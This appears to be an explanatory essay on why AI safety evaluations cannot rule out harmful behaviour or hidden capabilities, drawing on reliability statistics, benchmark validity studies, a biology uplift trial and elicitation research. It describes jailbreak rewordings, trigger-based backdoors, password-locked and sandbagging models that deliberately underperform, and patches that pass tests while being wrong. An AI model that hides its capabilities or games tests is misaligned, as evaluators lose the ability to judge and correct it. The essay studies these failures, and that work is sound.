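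Testing, repairing and testing again doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. To be confident that it hasn't, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, however much they tested the old version.

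Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for some time without failing. They started with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate, which they represented by treating all rates as equally plausible. After a failure-free period of length t0, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is t0 / (t0 + t). So after 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

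The same reasoning works for prompts. An observer who starts with no opinion about the chatbot's failure rate and then sees 520 clean replies should give even odds that the next 521 similar prompts will all get clean replies too. The chance that the next million all will is about one in 1,900.

Most observers have some opinion of a system before it is tested, so Littlewood and Strigini also considered that case. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure. One opinion that would let the observer accept the system after the test already gave it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised that probability by only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider such a starting opinion reasonable. They concluded that so short a test can't justify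 believing in such a system unless the observer already believed in it.

How much a clean test shows depends on which failure rates the observer considers possible. Someone who thinks the program is either nearly perfect or terrible learns a lot from 1,000 hours without a failure, because a terrible program would have failed by then. But the test barely helps distinguish a nearly perfect program from a fairly good one that fails once every 50,000 hours, which is usually the distinction in doubt for a critical system.

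Engineers can avoid the problem by designing the wider system so that its software can be less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, also gives about one in 10,000 as the lowest failure rate that engineers can feasibly measure by random testing. He adds that the test inputs must occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation.

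Chatbots are in one respect easier to test than flight-control software, because a developer can send a chatbot a million separate prompts in parallel and have the replies by the evening. A flight computer takes in new data ten or more times a second, so each hour of flight contains many chances to fail. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and they deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they say that once the tests are large enough, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test harness and the oracle are completely trustworthy.

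This is a serious problem for AI evaluations, where the oracle is often another language model. If the oracle wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a million prompts produce about a hundred false alarms for people to read. If it always misses some kind of harmful reply, such as instructions disguised as a story, the evaluation will not detect that kind, however many prompts it uses.

### "The test prompts are harder than real ones"

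A developer may object that 5,700 harmful replies per million is far too pessimistic. The testers chose the 520 prompts because they were hard and did not sample them from real use, where most people ask a chatbot for things like recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

This is correct for ordinary traffic. If one message in 1,000 resembles the test prompts and the rest never lead to harm, the bound for all messages is about six harmful replies per million. But this figure counts the same harmful replies against more messages, and people who make harmful requests still get an answer just as often.

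A more ambitious version of the objection is that a chatbot that copes with the hardest prompts must also cope with easier ones. That would follow if prompts had a fixed order of difficulty, and Angell and colleagues tested something close to this. They took 309 harmful questions from the public benchmark StrongREJECT and had another model, Grok-3, reword each one 25 times without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewordings often changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the worst exaggerates the typical effect, but testers who think they have chosen a hard prompt may still have chosen an easy version of it. The results also suggest that rewordings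 of a prompt are not always the near-duplicates that the correction for families allows for.

So the bound still holds only for prompts chosen in the same way. But testers can learn more from each hard prompt than whether one reply was harmful. Each prompt has some probability of getting a harmful reply, and that probability may differ greatly between two prompts that the model refused when tested.

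Angell and colleagues first estimated these probabilities by brute force. They sent each of 313 StrongREJECT questions 10,000 times to each of five openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies to each question, 74% had received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

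The judge may account for part of that rise. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would, by itself, make 63% of the questions appear to have received a harmful answer. Unless the judge's errors vary a lot between models, it is probably more accurate than that, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B is much lower. The 74% is also compatible with a low failure rate per reply, since a question with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try will probably get at least one over 10,000 tries.

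Sampling ten thousand replies per question is impractical for routine use, so Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling, a standard method for estimating how often rare events occur. They made an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity to make refusals less likely. Then they sampled replies from the copy and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose for simplicity that every harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely from the copy. If 50 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, each counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the estimate for the original is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

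This improves on the rule of three, which would need 30,000 clean replies to a question to support a bound of one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. It also still relies on a judge, and the estimate can be too low if the unsafe copy rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original would. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent that takes a hundred steps.

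Researchers can also use probabilities for individual prompts to forecast the risk in a much larger set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output, then extended the trend in the ten highest values to the larger set. For example, they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

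A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but a clean result alone gives no forecast of the worst prompt. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other sentences. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers change their approach, so the objection that test prompts are chosen rather than sampled applies to their forecasts too.

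### Adding other evidence

Developers usually have other evidence about a system besides its test results. They may have a good record with earlier models, and the chatbot may have a filter as well as its trained refusals. It seems reasonable that this evidence, combined with the test results, could support a claim of a much lower failure rate than 520 prompts can alone.

Littlewood and Strigini considered this in 1993 and agreed only in part. If a company's last ten products all met the required standard, and an observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. (After n successes out of n, it is (n + 1)/(n + 2).) That leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short, and it assumes that the new product is like the old ones. A long test without failures then raises the observer's confidence further, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement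 was not dramatic. Each piece of evidence gives only weak support for a very low failure rate, and combining several gives somewhat stronger support.

Adding a filter to a model looks promising because their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. If the model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful reply in 100, a harmful reply reaches the user once in 100,000 prompts. Aircraft engineers hoped for the same benefit in software. Separate teams would write versions of a program and the versions would vote, so the system would fail only if most of them went wrong at once.

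The hope depends on failures being independent, and experiments have produced evidence against that. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Some inputs are harder than others, and several programmers make mistakes on them. Similarly, a request in an unusual language might get past both a model and its filter if neither had much training in that language.

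Testers also can't easily confirm that two parts fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the voting system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would then estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. To rule out this error, they would have to test the whole system for as long as they would test a system with only one part.

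Rushby describes a way to multiply that avoids this trap. It applies to a complex system paired with a simple monitor, when engineers have grounds to think that the monitor may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. A mathematical proof about the monitor's program could supply such grounds. If the engineers put the chance that the monitor is imperfect at 1%, and the complex system fails once in 1,000 uses, they can multiply the two numbers and claim that the pair fails at most once in 100,000 uses. This works even if hard inputs tend to make both parts fail, because a perfect monitor has no failures that could coincide with the complex system's.

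The 1% is a judgement about the proof and its assumptions, and engineers have to defend it. They might be able to defend it for the bank's £500 cap on a travel agent's account, which takes a few lines of code. Defending it would be much harder for a filter that is a language model, because nobody has a proof that the filter catches every harmful reply. The developer would have to test the filter and the chatbot together to find out how often both fail on the same prompt.

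## Whether a test measures what its name says

The 520 clean replies put an upper limit on how often the chatbot answers prompts of that kind harmfully. The developer will probably publish the result under a heading such as "harmlessness" or "safety", but testing more prompts of the same kind can't establish whether that heading is accurate.

### Reliability and three kinds of validity

A test is reliable if testers who repeat it under the same conditions get much the same result. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. "Construct" is psychologists' term for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety in a person or reasoning ability in a model. Criterion validity is agreement between the scores and an outcome that matters, as when people who do well in a driving test go on to have fewer accidents. External validity means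 that a result also holds outside the test, with other users, tasks or conditions.

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but wrong, and anyone with a second scale can discover the error. A test that predicts the right outcome for the wrong reason is harder to notice. Suppose a shop wants an honest chatbot. It asks ten candidates 1,000 factual questions about its products and counts the false answers. A second round gives nearly the same scores, so the test is reliable. In a trial period, the chatbots with the best scores also attract the fewest complaints about false information, so the test has criterion validity too.

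Suppose a shop chooses a chatbot using an "honesty" test made up of factual questions, such as how long the standard guarantee lasts. The test measures knowledge, and because lying brings no advantage in it, the results can't distinguish an honest chatbot from one that tells the truth only when it has nothing to gain by lying. The shop instructs the winner to sell as many extended warranties as possible. The chatbot then tells customers that the standard guarantee lasts three months, although it correctly answered "two years" in the test. The wrong label does no harm until the shop relies on it to predict how the chatbot will behave in a new situation.

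A test can also measure its named property well and still fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained further to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks may have measured the models' knowledge correctly, and the warm models presumably still had that knowledge but used it less when they talked to people.

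Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world the "evaluation gap", and give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named after. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Second, good scores don't reliably predict what happens with real users. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Third, testers can't foresee every way a system will fail.

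### What 445 benchmark papers did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers connect their benchmarks to the properties they say they measure. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

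One reviewer answered 21 questions about each paper, and a second reviewer independently answered them for a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The percentages below are therefore approximate, even though they are given with decimals.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured it. Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness, which have several possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether one model had beaten another by luck.

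That last figure is not the share of benchmarks that are valid, because a paper can omit the argument for a sound test or make a poor argument for a bad one. As Bean and colleagues acknowledge, the review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers. It misses benchmarks that companies release on their own, so it gives little direct information about the private tests that developers use to make release decisions.

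Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the property they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items and report the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination (test items appearing in training data), using statistics, analysing models' errors and arguing openly for the test's validity. Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer word problems, and an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the right number.

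A model can fail a GSM8K problem because it misreads the story, or because it reasons correctly and then multiplies wrongly. The benchmark's creators dealt with arithmetic errors by giving their own model a calculator, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues propose changing the benchmark itself so that a model can answer with an expression such as (12 × 4) − 7, which the scoring code then works out. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but question treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

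Their example of unrepresentative test questions comes from AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions some benchmarks reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions would therefore not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models do worse.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

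Psychologists rarely rely on a single test of a construct, so they give people several and compare the scores. Two tests of mathematical ability should rank people in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If the scores on all the tests correlate equally strongly, researchers have no grounds for calling any one of them a test of mathematics.

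Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford by the second author of the 445-paper review, applied this idea to 4,395 openly available models. Each model had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns started from a standard statistical model in which

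score on a task = weighted sum of a few hidden abilities + error peculiar to that task.

A computer estimates the weights and the abilities from the whole table of scores. Language models complicate this because larger ones do better at nearly everything. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, so the standard method found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this "ability" was mostly model size.

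Kearns made two changes. He let a model's size influence its abilities, and he transformed the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, on which performance starts at the level of guessing, rises steeply and then flattens out. He then found three abilities instead of a single dominant one. They explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He attributes this result to the allowance for size. But in his own comparison, a version with the S-shaped curve and no allowance for size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

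If the estimated abilities are real, they should predict scores on a task not used to estimate them. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how they depended on those abilities, and then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method. His method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap between the averages comes from one task.

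The thesis shows a useful way to check a label, but its result is weak. All of its tasks are multiple-choice puzzles, and none concerns safety. A developer could use the same approach to check whether scores on several tests of "harmlessness" correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of general ability. If they don't, "harmlessness" may be a misleading name for what the tests measure.

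### From test prompts to real ones

Even a test with the right name covers only the prompts in it. Kaur gives a short proof that a clean result on one collection of prompts sets no limit on failures in another. Let Q be the mix of prompts the testers drew from and P the mix the chatbot receives in use. A clean result limits the failure rate under Q. But suppose the chatbot fails on every prompt in a group A and on no others, and that A is extremely rare in Q but makes up almost all of P. The chatbot will then fail nearly always in use, even though the test will nearly always come out clean.

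For example, the chatbot might comply with any harmful request sent as a photograph of a handwritten note. If the testers typed all their prompts, they would find no failures, whether they used 520 prompts or five million. If attackers then discovered this weakness and sent only photographs, every attack would succeed.

To get from Q to P, the developer needs a linking assumption about how the two are related. A simple one is that no group of prompts, however defined, is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the test. The 520 clean replies gave an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate in the test, so if k is 10, the bound for use is 5.7%. If k is 200, the bound is above 100%, so the test puts no limit on the failure rate in use. No value of k works in the photograph example, because the test contained no photographs.

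Kaur also measured how much the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

One method compared the prompts' words, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 for similarity to each other by the first method and 0.19 by the second, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the users' queries by either method.

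This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, as expected. It leaves open how closely they resemble real attacks, which matters more for a claim about misuse. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would answer the question. Differences in text are also an imperfect guide to differences in behaviour, because a model may respond differently to similar requests or in the same way to dissimilar ones.

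Test results often don't carry over to real use when requests are reworded. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A model that refuses "how do people make this?" but answers "how did people make this?" has learned to react to the wording. Kaur therefore wants developers to report how consistently a model refuses different versions of the same request, and how much better new kinds of attack work than familiar ones.

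### Biology questions and laboratory work

The difference between a test score and its usual interpretation has the most serious consequences in biology. Leading models outperform experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. These benchmarks consist largely of questions written by experts, which a model can answer without anyone doing laboratory work. Yet people often take the scores as a sign that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

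Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the interpretation directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

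The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the group with AI models (5.2%) and five in the group without them (6.6%) completed all three. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

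So models with high benchmark scores did not help these novices much. Hong and colleagues suggest several explanations. A novice may follow a wrong answer, where an expert could notice the error and ask a better question. For the DNA task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also not have used the models well, although those who used them more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

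The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. With so few successes in either group, it could have missed a sizeable effect by chance. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The actual trial's 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

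Other results in the trial favour the models. Among participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

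The findings are also limited because most participants worked with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and they expect novices to become better at using such models. The laboratory made the task easier by supplying equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, but it also made the task harder by barring participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help.

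Medical researchers would call the benchmark score a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. Kaur applies medicine's rule that a surrogate supports claims about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. One trial can't show whether biology benchmarks do this. Researchers would need several trials, with models whose scores differ widely, to see whether novices succeed more often as scores rise.

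### Code that passes and code that people accept

Automatic scoring seems safer in programming because testers can run the code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a software project's code and a real report of a problem in it. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes meant to solve the problem, and succeeds if the patched program passes a set of tests. In real projects, maintainers consider more than test results when they decide whether to merge a patch into the program.

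Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, and an agent fixes this by deleting apostrophes from all names. If the test checks only that the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. A maintainer would reject it because letters to customers like Mrs O'Brien would now misspell their names.

*SWE-Bench++* (2025), which describes an automated way to build coding benchmarks, acknowledges that when a project has few tests, patches may pass them and still fail human review. Automatic tests can also be unfair to the agent. Software developers who screened a sample of SWE-bench tasks raised concerns, such as vague problem descriptions or unfair tests, that led to the removal of 68.3% of the sample, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026).

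*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches that coding agents wrote to make programs faster in real projects. It found no association between whether a patch included tests and whether maintainers merged it, though some of the groups it compared were small. Most of the merged patches that included tests had tests that the old, slow code also passed, so those tests can't show that the patch made anything faster.

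Maintainers more often accepted small patches that removed code than patches that added large new mechanisms. A benchmark that counts only passes would score both the same. But a merge is an imperfect criterion too, since the maintainers accepted many patches meant to improve speed even though the tests provided no evidence that they did. To validate a coding benchmark properly, researchers would have to show maintainers both passing and failing patches, without the scores, and also measure whether the patches worked.

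### Ranking and early warning

Someone who accepts all these criticisms can still defend using imperfect tests. A nurse with twenty patients can use a thermometer to decide whom to see first, even though it doesn't measure how ill they are. Similarly, a benchmark might rank models correctly or warn of a danger even if its score has no exact meaning.

A test can rank models on a property if their scores rise with that property. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, so a model that beats another on one task will often beat it on others. Most benchmarks are therefore adequate for choosing between a very weak model and a very strong one. After he allowed for model size, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, where one benchmark is a poorer guide to performance on another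 task. The tasks Kearns compared were also puzzles, and the correlation between performance on a puzzle and performance in a job could well be lower.

A ranking can also fail when developers change something that the benchmark doesn't measure. The models trained to sound warm kept their benchmark rankings while their advice got worse. Training a model specifically for a popular benchmark may raise its score with little improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

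A test can give early warning if it measures something a model needs before it can cause the harm. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. If testers have tried hard to get good answers and the score is still low, they have some reason to put off an expensive laboratory trial. A high score is a reason to run the trial, or to add safeguards in the meantime. The intermediate steps in the trial by Hong and colleagues could also give early warning, because better models would probably help novices complete more of the steps before they helped many more novices finish.

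A warning of this kind can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. A false alarm leads to a trial that finds little or a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, and a developer may gladly accept either when the possible harm is an epidemic. A test used for reassurance needs a closer connection to the outcome. If a developer releases a chatbot because it refused 520 typed requests, and refusing typed requests turns out to be a poor guide to refusing photographed ones, the harm falls on the attackers' victims.

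## Why failing to find a capability does not show its absence

Suppose the chatbot developer wants to know whether its model could break into a company's network for a criminal who got past its refusals. The testers switch off the refusals as far as they can, set up fifty practice servers with known weaknesses, and tell the model to break in, but it fails on all fifty. These failures don't show that the model can't carry out such attacks, which is what the developer would like to report.

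Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can't support a report like that. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. If a system carries out a task, it has the capability to do so.
2. If a system fails at a task, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.
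3. No known method shows that testers have elicited everything a system can do.
4. So tests can show that a system is capable of at least so much (a lower bound), but not that it is capable of no more (an upper bound).

If the scoring rule is sound, the first premise is true as a matter of logic, because a system that has broken into a server must be able to break into that server.

Failing to find a capability does not show its absence, partly because of what people mean by a capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers to typical examples of a task, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary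 is not, because the dictionary supplies knowledge the model may lack. On this definition, a failure shows only that the prompts the testers tried did not draw out the capability, and another reasonable prompt still might.

As the photographed requests showed, a model can pass a test and still fail often in use if the inputs that cause failure are rare in the test but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be when testers see only a model's outputs. Suppose one model is harmful only after a trigger that occurs in one test prompt in 10,000 but in half of the prompts in real use, and a second model is never harmful. Whatever method a tester with 520 test prompts uses to estimate the failure rate in use, the estimate for at least one of the two models will be wrong by about 12 percentage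 points or more on average. Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't solve the problem if the trigger is as hard to guess as a password. Access to the model's internals can help, but Srivastava's result for that case assumes a sufficiently accurate way of reading them. The proof shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common.

The third premise is empirical. It describes the methods that testers have today, and somebody may invent a better one.

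It follows from the premises that failing to find a capability never proves it is absent. But Barnett and Thiergart also hold that such failures are not even strong evidence of absence. This stronger claim needs a further empirical premise, that testers often miss capabilities that are there. If skilled testers nearly always found them, fifty failures would be good evidence of absence, though not proof. Most of the disagreement is about this empirical premise.

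### GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows

The best-known evidence that a test can miss a capability comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024. In some of its tasks, the model has to find an input that exploits a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside memory for and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored an average of 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

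Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tasks were unrealistically hard. The benchmark gave the model a program's entire source file and allowed it to reply only with the input. The model could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. Glazunov and Brand built a harness called Naptime, which gave the model a tool for browsing code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answer, with up to 16 steps in each attempt. The same GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 with one attempt at each task and 1.00 with ten.

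The benchmark gives partial credit, so the first figure is not quite accurate when Barnett and Thiergart describe these results as the model exploiting 5%, 71% and 100% of the vulnerabilities. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original test, every solution they got was partial, so the old harness had missed even more of the model's capability than the figures suggest. Extra attempts alone would not have revealed that capability, since twenty attempts at each task with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20.

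Weaker models gained much less from Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 after twenty attempts, hardly better than its 0.19 with the original prompt, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26. Then Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, and Flash's score rose to 0.72. Before that change, a tester could reasonably have decided that these models had reached their limit. Flash's improvement supports the third premise better than the more famous figures do, because expert testers who already had a good harness had still not elicited what the model could do.

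Their work also shows why the first premise needs a sound scoring rule. In another set of tasks, the model had to make a program crash, but many of the programs contained an unintended, much easier way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so some of the earlier successes were evidence of a lesser skill. Even the valid successes don't establish a lower bound on real hacking ability, because each puzzle is guaranteed to contain a fault, and much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look for one.

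### Two scores on one day

Elicitation gaps of this size still occur. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes the two harnesses behind these scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history of long games instead of cutting it off.

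ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other harness. The higher scores did not come from a bigger budget, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

OpenAI had reported the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest moves. The model therefore had to work out the game again after each action. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later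 showed an even larger gap.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features built for it. But the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do. The 62.7% was a correct lower bound on its ability at these games but would have been a very poor upper bound.

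*Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites a similar finding by the evaluation organisation METR. On some agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

### Better testers than attackers

One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that nobody needs to know everything a model can do, because an attacker can use only the capabilities he manages to elicit. If the testers are better at eliciting capabilities than any attacker they worry about, their failure on the fifty servers is reassuring even though the model might be capable of more.

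Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that has had no safety training, or permission to train it specifically for the dangerous task. These advantages last only while attackers can't get the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). If the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, attackers can do the same training. A claim that relies on the testers' advantage therefore also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

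How skilled the testers need to be depends on the attacker. They can probably outdo an amateur, but a national intelligence agency has far more money and specialised staff. Its abilities are also secret, so testers can't easily find out whether they have matched it. Barnett and Thiergart add that such an agency may have little use for a model that is no better than its own experts. The model would be more useful to it if it could do something new, or do ordinary work so cheaply that attacks became possible on a much larger scale.

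Attackers also have more time than testers, who may have only a few weeks before release. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in use, and they can learn from what other people discover. Project Zero published its harness design within months of the benchmark that had made GPT-4 Turbo look harmless. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations at the time were extremely likely to miss important threats or to elicit too little of a model's capability. GPT-4 Turbo is a good example of too little elicitation, though it doesn't show how often dedicated teams working on dangerous capabilities make the same mistake.

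The reply doesn't cover harm from a system that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that such a system might use capabilities that no human had managed to elicit, so it would not be enough for evaluators to elicit more than attackers can. This is a conjecture about more advanced systems, and they did not observe it.

### Training the model to do the task

Besides prompting the model, testers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues created models with hidden capabilities that they already knew about. They trained these models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they used fine-tuning to try to recover the full performance without the password.

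Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subset of problems also unlocked performance on others. But demonstrations that were often wrong gave worse results, no matter how many there were.

Barnett and Thiergart object that this method fails where it matters most, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that no human has. If a model could find a kind of security hole that people have never thought of, testers would have no examples to train it on. Testers can partly get around this if they can recognise success, as they can with a break-in, by rewarding the model whenever it succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this recovered most of the hidden performance when the model also had reasonably good demonstrations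 to start from. But a model that never succeeds gets no reward and learns nothing. Fine-tuning also doesn't reveal what the model could do with better tools, and better tools accounted for much of the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise at the UK AI Security Institute with models that one team had built to mislead another. Prompting was unreliable. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that had been trained to hide it. Demonstrations of other tasks did not, so testers have to know which capability they are looking for. Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

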